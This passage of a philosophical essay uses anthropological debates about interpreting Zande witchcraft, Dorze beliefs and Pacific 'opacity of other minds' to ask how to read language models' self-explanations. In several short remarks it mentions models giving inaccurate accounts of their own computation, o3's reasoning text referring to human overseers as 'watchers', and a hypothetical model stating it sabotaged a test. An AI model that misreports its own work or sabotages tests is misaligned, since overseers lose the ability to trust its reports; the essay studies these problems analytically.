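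The belief also explained coincidences that natural causes did not. If termites weakened a granary and it fell on a man, the Azande knew that termites had brought it down, but they used witchcraft to explain why it fell while he was sitting under it. Witchcraft was also the only one of these causes that anyone could do something about, because it came from a person. When the accused man was told of the oracle's verdict, he would say he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blow water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill. That usually settled the matter, unless someone had died.

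Evans-Pritchard was sure that witches were imaginary, but he still learned about relations between neighbours from the accusations. People gave the oracle only the names of neighbours they were on bad terms with, so an accusation was good evidence of a quarrel. The lack of an accusation was weaker evidence of good relations, especially for nobles, whom nobody accused.

### Did the Azande contradict themselves?

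Some philosophers have tried to remove the contradiction by attributing an unusual logic to the Azande. French describes Cooper's 1975 proposal that they treated the claim about inheritance as neither true nor false. The conclusion would then not follow, which would explain their lack of interest in it. Salmon replied in 1978 that if "all Azande are witches" were neither true nor false, the same would have to apply to "not all Azande are witches". But the Azande would have regarded the second statement as true, because autopsies had shown that some people had no witchcraft substance.

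Salmon thought the Azande reasoned in the ordinary way. They could see the conclusion was false, so they rejected a premise, either by saying that some witchcraft substance was cool or by limiting inheritance to close relatives. Triplett later defended a similar view. Jennings objected that these were individual reactions and not an established part of Zande thought. A reply to an anthropologist's awkward question is weak evidence of a settled belief. The claim that a witch was a bastard is better evidence, because families made it when they had something to lose.

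In *Zande Sorites* (2014), the philosopher Roy Sorensen compares the inheritance argument to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but someone who accepts this at every step must eventually call a single grain a heap. Most people reject that conclusion without being able to say which step was wrong, and they keep using the word "heap". If the inheritance argument works the same way, the Azande's reaction to it was no stranger than most people's reaction to the heap paradox.

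There is also an easy way to make their beliefs consistent. Suppose that each step of inheritance holds with a probability of 90 percent. Second cousins are six steps apart, three up to their common great-grandfather and three down, so the probability that the link holds all the way is:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

On this reading, close relatives should attract the most suspicion, as they did in practice. But the numbers are invented, and nothing in Evans-Pritchard's account suggests that the Azande thought in probabilities. An interpreter who adopted this reading might be crediting them with a theory that none of them held.

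### Winch's case against pressing the contradiction

The philosopher Peter Winch thought the mistake was to press the argument at all. Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes Winch's 1964 essay "Understanding a Primitive Society", which describes the European as "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go". Winch objected to more than Evans-Pritchard's disbelief in witches, as the blog post *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) points out. He objected that Evans-Pritchard judged Zande beliefs as if they were a scientific theory. Scientists want to be able to draw any valid inference from a theory, so a contradiction anywhere in it is a serious fault. Winch argued that Zande ideas about witchcraft were not meant to provide scientific understanding.

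He supported this with Wittgenstein's example of a game that the first player can always win by a simple trick nobody has noticed. Once someone points out the trick, the game is no longer worth playing. If the contradiction had undermined Zande witchcraft in the same way, the Azande should have lost confidence in their beliefs when Evans-Pritchard pointed it out. They understood him and carried on as before, which suggests that the practice never depended on the inference.

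A more familiar example is the saying that the customer is always right, which is meant to guide how staff treat people. It seems to imply that two customers who disagree are both right, but this gives a shop manager no reason to abandon it, because someone who tries to refute the saying has misunderstood it.

According to Lukes, Winch held that beliefs must be checkable against something independent of them, and that we cannot understand a way of thinking unless it meets some demand for consistency. But we have to learn what counts as consistent from how people use the ideas in their lives. Winch suggested that Zande rites might express a recognition that life is subject to chance, and give people ways to deal with resentment and misfortune.

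H. O. Mounce, in an article also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, objected that Winch had shown only that Zande magic may make sense, not that it does. Sharrock defends Winch in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, arguing that he was describing what it is to understand people, not prescribing a method for doing it. This is a fair defence of Winch's aims, but it gives an anthropologist no way to tell when a sympathetic reading is wrong.

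Winch's suggestion about rites also does not cover everything the Azande did. According to Evans-Pritchard, men would live only in places for which the oracles gave a favourable answer. People who choose where to live based on an answer are treating it as information. Winch may still be right that they had no use for a general theory of inheritance, but some of their beliefs were about matters of fact and could be wrong.

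### Gellner's case against too much charity

The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner attacked sympathetic interpretation in his 1962 essay "Concepts and Society". Anthropologists of the time often explained strange statements by placing them in their social context. Gellner pointed out that an interpreter has to decide how much context to include. Interpreters who assume from the start that a statement must make sense can keep adding context until it does, so nothing could count as evidence that the statement was incoherent.

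He also argued that incoherence can be part of how a society works. He imagined a society with the word "boble", which applies both to brave and generous people and to people who hold certain offices. Because its members do not distinguish the two uses, officials enjoy the respect due to brave and generous people without having to behave that way. A charitable interpreter might decide that "boble" has two separate, clear meanings. This would make the word coherent but hide its social function, because the officials benefit only while people confuse the two meanings.

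Gellner's real example came from his fieldwork among the Berbers of central Morocco, where hereditary holy men settled disputes between tribes. People believed God had chosen these men, and that they were prosperous and generous without counting the cost. A man who really gave without counting the cost would soon stop being prosperous. Gellner thought the tribes themselves in effect chose the holy men, by treating only some candidates as holy. The holy men could not have had the same authority if everyone had described the arrangement accurately.

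The Azande provide an example that suits Gellner better than the inheritance argument does. They believed that witchcraft caused nearly every death. When someone died, relatives used magic to kill the witch responsible, and Evans-Pritchard describes how they later learned from an oracle that the magic had killed a certain neighbour. But the neighbour's family would also use magic to avenge him. One family therefore saw his death as the just punishment of a witch, while the other saw it as a murder by witchcraft.

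This worked because each family kept the name of its victim secret, so few people could compare the two accounts. The princes knew both accounts because their oracles had to confirm each act of vengeance. When Evans-Pritchard asked one of them, Gangura, how a death could be both things at once, he smiled and admitted the system was not perfect. An interpreter who found a consistent meaning for all these statements would have no reason to notice the secrecy that allowed every family to feel avenged.

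Winch and Gellner therefore disagree less about the evidence than they seem to. Winch's reading fits when people ignore a contradiction because nothing they do depends on the inference that produces it, while Gellner's fits when they have to hide the contradiction or keep it vague for the practice to continue. One way to tell which reading fits is to see what happens when people learn of the contradiction. Evans-Pritchard's questions about inheritance made no difference to anyone, but if families had made their victims' names public, they could hardly have gone on avenging deaths as before.

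### Why an interpreter has to assume agreement

Interpreters still need charity, despite Gellner's warning. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests the guess by saying "gavagai" in various situations to see whether speakers agree. But they would agree in the same situations if the word meant "undetached parts of a rabbit", because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees its parts. Quine called the linguist's task radical translation, and argued that more than one translation will always fit the speakers' behaviour.

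A linguist translating an unfamiliar language has to assume that speakers usually agree to a sentence when it is true. Translating logical words relies on the same assumption. If adding a word to a sentence makes speakers reject what they previously accepted, the linguist can translate that word as "not". If the translation has speakers accepting obvious contradictions such as "it is raining and it is not raining", it is probably wrong. Quine's rule was that, beyond a certain point, a speaker's silliness is less likely than bad translation.

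This rule does not settle the Zande case. If someone accepts an obvious contradiction, we have reason to doubt that we understand their word for "not". But the contradiction about inheritance emerges only after several steps of reasoning, and people everywhere fail to notice contradictions that take that many steps to reach.

Donald Davidson turned Quine's point into a general account of interpretation in the 1970s. Which sentences people accept depends both on what the words mean to them and on what they believe. An interpreter who starts with only the accepted sentences therefore has to work out both the meanings and the beliefs. Davidson's solution, his principle of charity, was to assume that speakers are mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and to work out the meanings on that basis.

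In one of his examples, a two-masted boat called a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast placed further back. The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. To decide which, the listener has to rely on many other beliefs that they share, such as that there is a boat and that it has two masts. If the companion seemed to be wrong about all of these as well, the listener would have no reason to think the remark was about the boat.

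Anthropologists rely on a similar assumption. French describes Hollis and Lukes's view that translators need a "bridgehead" of simple, shared beliefs about everyday matters before they can interpret stranger ones. Evans-Pritchard could use this approach because most of what the Azande talked about was ordinary common sense.

Charity misleads when an interpreter applies it to each statement separately. Davidson's argument shows that most of a speaker's beliefs must be true, but not which ones. An interpreter who wanted the shoppers to be right about the stockings could decide that by "finer knit" they meant "furthest to the right". Their statements would then be true, but the translation would be absurd. In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed that interpreters should attribute the beliefs a person in the speaker's position would understandably have, including mistaken ones. On this principle, the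 shoppers meant what they said and were wrong.

### Leopards that keep the fasts

Sometimes a speaker says something clear and seems sincere, but does not act on it. Many of the Dorze of southern Ethiopia are Orthodox Christians and fast on Wednesdays and Fridays. In *Rethinking Symbolism* (published in English in 1975), the anthropologist Dan Sperber reports that the Dorze considered the leopard a Christian animal that also keeps these fasts. Yet they guarded their livestock just as carefully on fast days as on other days.

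This behaviour alone would not prove much. If losing an animal is far worse than having to guard it, a herder should stay on watch even when an attack is quite unlikely. But Sperber reports that the herders were not worried that some leopards might be bad Christians. They believed both that leopards fast and that they are always dangerous, and did not connect the two beliefs.

Sperber explained such cases in his 1982 essay "Apparently Irrational Beliefs". People hold some beliefs as facts about the world and use them freely to draw conclusions and make decisions. Other beliefs are closer to quotations. A Dorze herder may believe that "leopards are Christian" is true because his elders say so, without settling what it means. Sperber called an idea semi-propositional if it is too vague to pick out a single claim. The herder can sincerely accept, repeat and defend such an idea without using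 it to decide when to guard his goats.

Many people hold scientific beliefs this way. Someone may be sure space is curved because physicists say so, but have no idea what would be different if it were flat. It would be a mistake to call this person irrational, or to use the belief to predict anything except what they will say about it.

Sperber's account suggests that an investigator can interpret a baffling statement by comparing what people would do if they took it as a plain fact with what they actually do. If they do not act on it, the investigator looks at who makes the statement, on what occasions, and what happens afterwards.

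In an example French gives, a visitor reported in 1894 that the Bororo of Brazil insisted they were red macaws. The anthropologist Christopher Crocker later found that only the men made this claim. Bororo women kept macaws as pets, and the men depended on the women in important ways. Crocker concluded that the men were commenting ironically on their own position. But the comparison also relied on a belief that both men and macaws were in contact with spirits, and Sperber pointed out that this belief was not a metaphor. So even a good interpretation of one statement may leave another to explain.

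### Interpreting what a model says

A charitable reading may give a language model a coherence that it lacks. When GPT-5.2 reversed its choice after the men and women in the car dilemma changed places, a sympathetic reader could invent a subtle principle that justified both answers, although the reversal may have been chance. If Batson is right to compare a model with a book, there may be no single view behind its statements. But a reader who dismissed o3's odd reasoning text as gibberish would miss that "watchers" often stood for human overseers. Charity is also less reliable for what models tell us about themselves than for what they tell us about the world. We can understand Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 and still have no reason to believe it.

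The philosopher David Chalmers combines interpretation with evidence from inside the model in his 2025 paper "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence". He wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or considering it likely that something is the case. His long-term goal is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system.

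Chalmers draws on the philosopher David Lewis's version of radical interpretation, which asks how someone could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about that person. For an AI system, an interpreter would start from the facts about its computation, behaviour and surroundings, which is much more evidence than Quine's linguist had. Two interpretations that fit everything a model writes may still imply different things about its activations, and researchers could then use an intervention to choose between them.

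Existing methods provide only parts of such a record. A probe can test for a particular proposition, but researchers have to choose it in advance. They don't have to choose the features in an attribution graph in advance, but these usually correspond to concepts rather than complete propositions. A chain of thought contains complete propositions, but it may leave out or misstate what produced the answer.

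When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked the question about Dallas, its features for Dallas and Texas were active, but they might also be active if the model judged that Dallas is not in Texas, or merely read a sentence that mentioned both. The case for recording a judgement that Dallas is in Texas depends on both the features and the intervention that changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

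For 36 + 59, the record should contain the judgement that the answer is 95, but not a step of carrying the 1. The model's claim that it carried the 1 is like the Dorze belief about leopards, because the model repeats the claim but does not use it to add. A complete record would therefore have to distinguish the statements a model is disposed to make from the ones its computation relies on.

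## What can be known about a mind or system that stays opaque?

In several Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what another person is thinking, and they avoid guessing at motives. The anthropologists Robbins and Rumsey called this the doctrine of the opacity of other minds in their *Introduction* to a 2008 journal issue on the subject. Mayer (2012), in *Opacity of other minds, empathy and 'mindreading' in Samoa*, notes that anthropologists have reported very similar claims among Maya groups in Mexico and Central America. Interpreters, by contrast, usually assume that they may try to work out what a speaker is thinking.

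### Judging people by what they do

About 4,000 Korowai live in the lowland forests of Indonesian Papua. In *Anarchists for the State*, the anthropologist Rupert Stasch reports that they used to live far apart, in single or paired houses, so that nobody could tell anyone else what to do. If someone asks what another person is planning, a Korowai may reply, "It's not as though we share the same mind!" Stasch interprets the reply as a statement about both knowledge and politics, because it leaves the other person the authority to speak for themselves.

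The Korowai can still tell when someone is angry. *Think Twice*, a study of their language, reports that their word for anger refers to outward behaviour, such as shouting, picking up a bow and arrows or refusing to share food. A neighbour who sees this can decide to keep away without guessing what the angry person is thinking.

Samoans make similar claims about other minds, although their society has strict ranks. Duranti (2014) finds that they tend to interpret an action by its social effects rather than by the thought behind it. In *Governing Opacity*, Buitron and Steinmüller add that Samoans care more about what someone of a given rank ought to do than about what the individual meant. A person can therefore be responsible for the consequences of an act even if nobody has established a motive.

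Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, people rely on what someone has said. Mayer describes research by Bambi Schieffelin, who found that adults teach children not to guess at the meaning of unclear remarks. Once a person has put a thought into words, others may repeat it, but they have to quote it and name the source. They are then responsible for the accuracy of the quotation, not for a theory about the speaker. Duranti suspects that reluctance to speculate about other minds generally protects the potential guesser, since anyone who claims to know another's motive may have to answer for it.

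### A belief about minds or a rule about speech?

The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes mental opacity as the idea that one cannot know, or should not presume to know, what someone else is thinking. These are different ideas, because people who follow a rule against presuming may still be very good at guessing what others think.

Robbins found some evidence for the first idea among the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, who had converted to Christianity and had to learn to confess their sins. Some nearly killed themselves out of shame after a public confession. Robbins argued that confession would not have been so hard if they had always spoken sincerely and interpreted each other's words by the intentions behind them. *Understanding Other People (Or Not)*, a blog post about his article, also mentions his point that societies which insist on opacity often lack the usual concepts of lying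 and thanking, or have very different ones.

Mayer replies that the Urapmin had trouble with minds that confession had suddenly exposed, not with reading hidden ones. Their shame suggests that they understood what a confession revealed. Robbins also acknowledged that the difficulty might reflect the institutions in which people speak rather than what goes on in their heads.

Buitron and Steinmüller describe Webb Keane's view that claims about the opacity of other minds concern talk about intentions, including what people may treat as public evidence of a private state. Schieffelin's work supports this view. She found that the Bosavi obviously interpret one another but do not consider it proper to discuss their interpretations. Robbins and Rumsey accept that the ability to infer mental states may be universal. Mayer reviewed ten anthropological reports, and none supported the idea that people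 really cannot know other minds.

The Korowai provide the clearest evidence that people can follow such a rule and still reason about other minds. In 1996, several families were preparing a feast in the forest when they heard police were coming to a nearby village. They sent relatives to sit in their village houses so the police would think everyone was living there, as the state wanted. The police never came. In 2017, the founders of a new village called it Miskin, Indonesian for "poor". They expected a distant official to wonder about the name, learn that a rival official had neglected them, and decide to help. Other officials objected to the name, and the man it was meant for probably never heard it, so nobody knows whether the prediction was right.

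Stasch suggests that the villagers could predict the official's thoughts without violating his autonomy because they presented themselves as his inferiors and left him to draw his own conclusion. So the rule against speculating depends on the situation. Eve Danziger and Duranti disagree over a similar question. Duranti (2017) holds that people everywhere can in principle imagine trading places with others, while Danziger treats cases where Samoans do not take another person's perspective as possible counterexamples. But people may have this ability without always using it.

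The evidence favours a rule about speech as the main explanation, so a refusal to talk about a mind is weak evidence of ignorance about it. The same applies when a language model denies having access to its own states, since Gemma reported far more injected concepts after researchers removed its refusal direction.

### When a misunderstanding is informative

An outsider who misunderstands a people may learn something about his or her own assumptions. *On Ethnographic Misunderstanding and the Perils of Context* (Fabian, 1995) treats misunderstanding as a source of ethnographic knowledge, and the recent history of the Korowai shows how it can be one. The Korowai founded villages, sought out officials as patrons and began to divide themselves into "heads" and "people", which startled Stasch when he returned in 2017. Influential theories of societies without rulers had implied that they would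 flee from the state.

He concluded that Korowai equality included a strong desire to have what others had, and that their love of autonomy had never been the individualism a European reader might imagine. Once they could compare themselves with townspeople, accepting a superior seemed to them a way to escape a more painful inequality. Many Korowai gave him this explanation. The failed prediction was informative because it exposed a particular assumption, and replacing that assumption explained both the old behaviour and the new.

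Other failures to understand reveal nothing about how a mind or system normally works. If an anthropologist mishears a word on a poor recording, a clearer recording can resolve the confusion without changing anyone's view of the speaker. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 produced garbled reasoning on a faulty server, including the phrase "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". A reader could have searched for a private idea behind that phrase without learning anything about how the model normally reasons.

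Gemini's claim that it had read its poem aloud is more like the Korowai case. The claim is baffling only if the reader assumes it reports an event. If the model was instead imitating how writers talk about their work, it should also describe other habits of writers, such as leaving a draft overnight, and an investigator can check whether it does.

The anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro calls a related approach "controlled equivocation". As Lafuente (2026) explains in *Archerithms and Algotypes*, when two systems of thought use the same word for different things, the interpreter studies the difference instead of hiding it behind a smooth translation. Lafuente uses the approach to compare algorithms with Jungian archetypes, a comparison she presents partly as a playful exploration. The approach seems more useful for words such as "thinking", which developers use for a section of generated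 text and users may take to mean everything that led to the answer.

The Martinican writer Édouard Glissant argued in *Poetics of Relation* (1990) that everyone has a right to opacity. He objected that attempts to understand other peoples often reduce them to the interpreter's own standards, and he thought people could live together without becoming transparent to one another. This ethical position may give an investigator a reason to stop asking questions, but it has no bearing on whether an answer is true.

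### Opacity in science and machine learning

Philosophers of science use "opacity" for processes as well as minds. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its elements that are relevant to knowledge. A process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

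Opacity, on this definition, depends on the person and the time. A model may be more opaque to a user than to its developer, and less opaque to both after a year of research. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds the practical condition that whoever is responsible for a decision must be able to follow the steps in time to use what they learn. An explanation that takes researchers a month may be excellent science but come too late for a doctor to use.

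In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. Lafuente summarises them as deliberate secrecy, most people's lack of technical training, and the complexity of models, which even experts find hard to interpret. Secrecy prevented Singh and colleagues from repeating Lindsey's experiments on the same Claude model. An organisation can end secrecy by giving outsiders access, but that alone will not make a complex model understandable. Anyone can read a self-explanation, so it seems to help people who lack technical training, but one that describes the wrong mechanism leaves them worse informed than before.

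### How an opaque model can still teach something

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model without knowing its inner details. They need some idea of the general features the model relies on and, above all, evidence that its patterns correspond to what they want to understand. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

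Her example is a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. It was more accurate than the other models the researchers tried. But a simpler model, trained on the same data, had readable rules, and one of them gave patients with asthma a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals immediately put them in intensive care, so sending them home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not put the network into use.

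The example supports Sullivan's main point, because the readable model had the same faulty connection to the question of who could safely go home. Knowing all its rules would not have corrected this without medical knowledge. But the example also shows that inner details can matter more than her argument suggests, since the researchers found the problem because they could read one of the models.

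The link that matters for a self-explanation depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Suppose a model rates a patient's heart risk as high and gives cholesterol as the main reason. A doctor who wants to know whether cholesterol causes heart disease needs evidence from patients, and the model's activations hardly matter. But to find out whether cholesterol produced the rating, the doctor has to understand the model itself. Sullivan's argument does not justify ignoring the mechanism in that case, because the uncertain link is the one between the explanation and the computation.

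### What does not require inner reasons

People can use a model responsibly without knowing its inner reasons, much as Samoans can hold someone responsible without establishing a motive. Without access to a model's activations, a hospital can record how often the model's ratings are wrong, compare its errors across groups of patients and compensate anyone the model harms. Observers can also test whether an explanation predicts the model's next answers without that access.

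An investigator can test some claims about causes from behaviour alone. For example, they can test the claim that cholesterol determined the rating by changing the cholesterol value in the record. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 was about a step between the input and the answer. The model could have reached the correct sum with or without carrying the 1, so testing this claim requires examining or altering the network.

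Judging a system by its effects is not always enough for accountability either. Sullivan discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a person will reoffend, which is opaque partly because its maker keeps the algorithm secret. She argues that crime rates in a person's zip code, even if accurate, would not be an acceptable reason for a judge to deny parole, because the person could reply that what matters is what they themselves would do. A doctor could reasonably use the same kind of statistic to recommend a cancer screening. People who are entitled to a reason for a decision should get one that played a part in it, even if the system's overall results are good.

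Trust is also no substitute for evidence. Sullivan points out that Amazon can choose how to explain its recommendations by measuring which explanations make customers trust the site or buy more, without checking whether the explanations are faithful. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, compares AI with divination because both depend on trust in opaque processes. The Azande's oracle settled quarrels because people accepted its verdicts, whether or not they were true.

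How much evidence an investigator needs also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Schliesser quotes George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, who held that being unable to rule out a possible cause of an air crash can be reason enough to guard against it. By the same reasoning, if a model generates a statement that it sabotaged a test, a developer may have good reason to restrict the model before anyone has confirmed the statement, although doing so would not show that the statement was true.

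### Is a network's opacity only a matter of effort?

A network differs from another person's mind in that researchers can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. No anthropologist could do this with a Korowai villager. A network's opacity therefore seems to be a practical problem rather than a permanent one.

Schliesser is less optimistic, writing that language models have nothing like an aircraft's flight recorder, so it is hard to trace a failure back to the internal state that caused it. But unlike crash investigators, who cannot repeat the flight, a developer who saves the model, its settings and the full text can recompute almost exactly the same activations. At least for people with access to the model, understanding what happened is therefore much harder than recording it, as Lindsey and colleagues found with their attribution graphs.

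On one reading of Humphreys's definition, every operation is relevant, and the process that produces a token is therefore essentially opaque to any human being, however much effort they make. A model with one billion parameters performs roughly two billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person who checked one every second without a break would need about 63 years to follow the production of a single token.

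Most questions about a self-explanation can be answered without tracing every operation in the model. Lindsey and colleagues explained Claude's addition with only two routes, each summarizing a very large number of operations. The effort also depends on the claim, since it is easier to confirm that the network performs one step than to rule out that it carries a digit anywhere.
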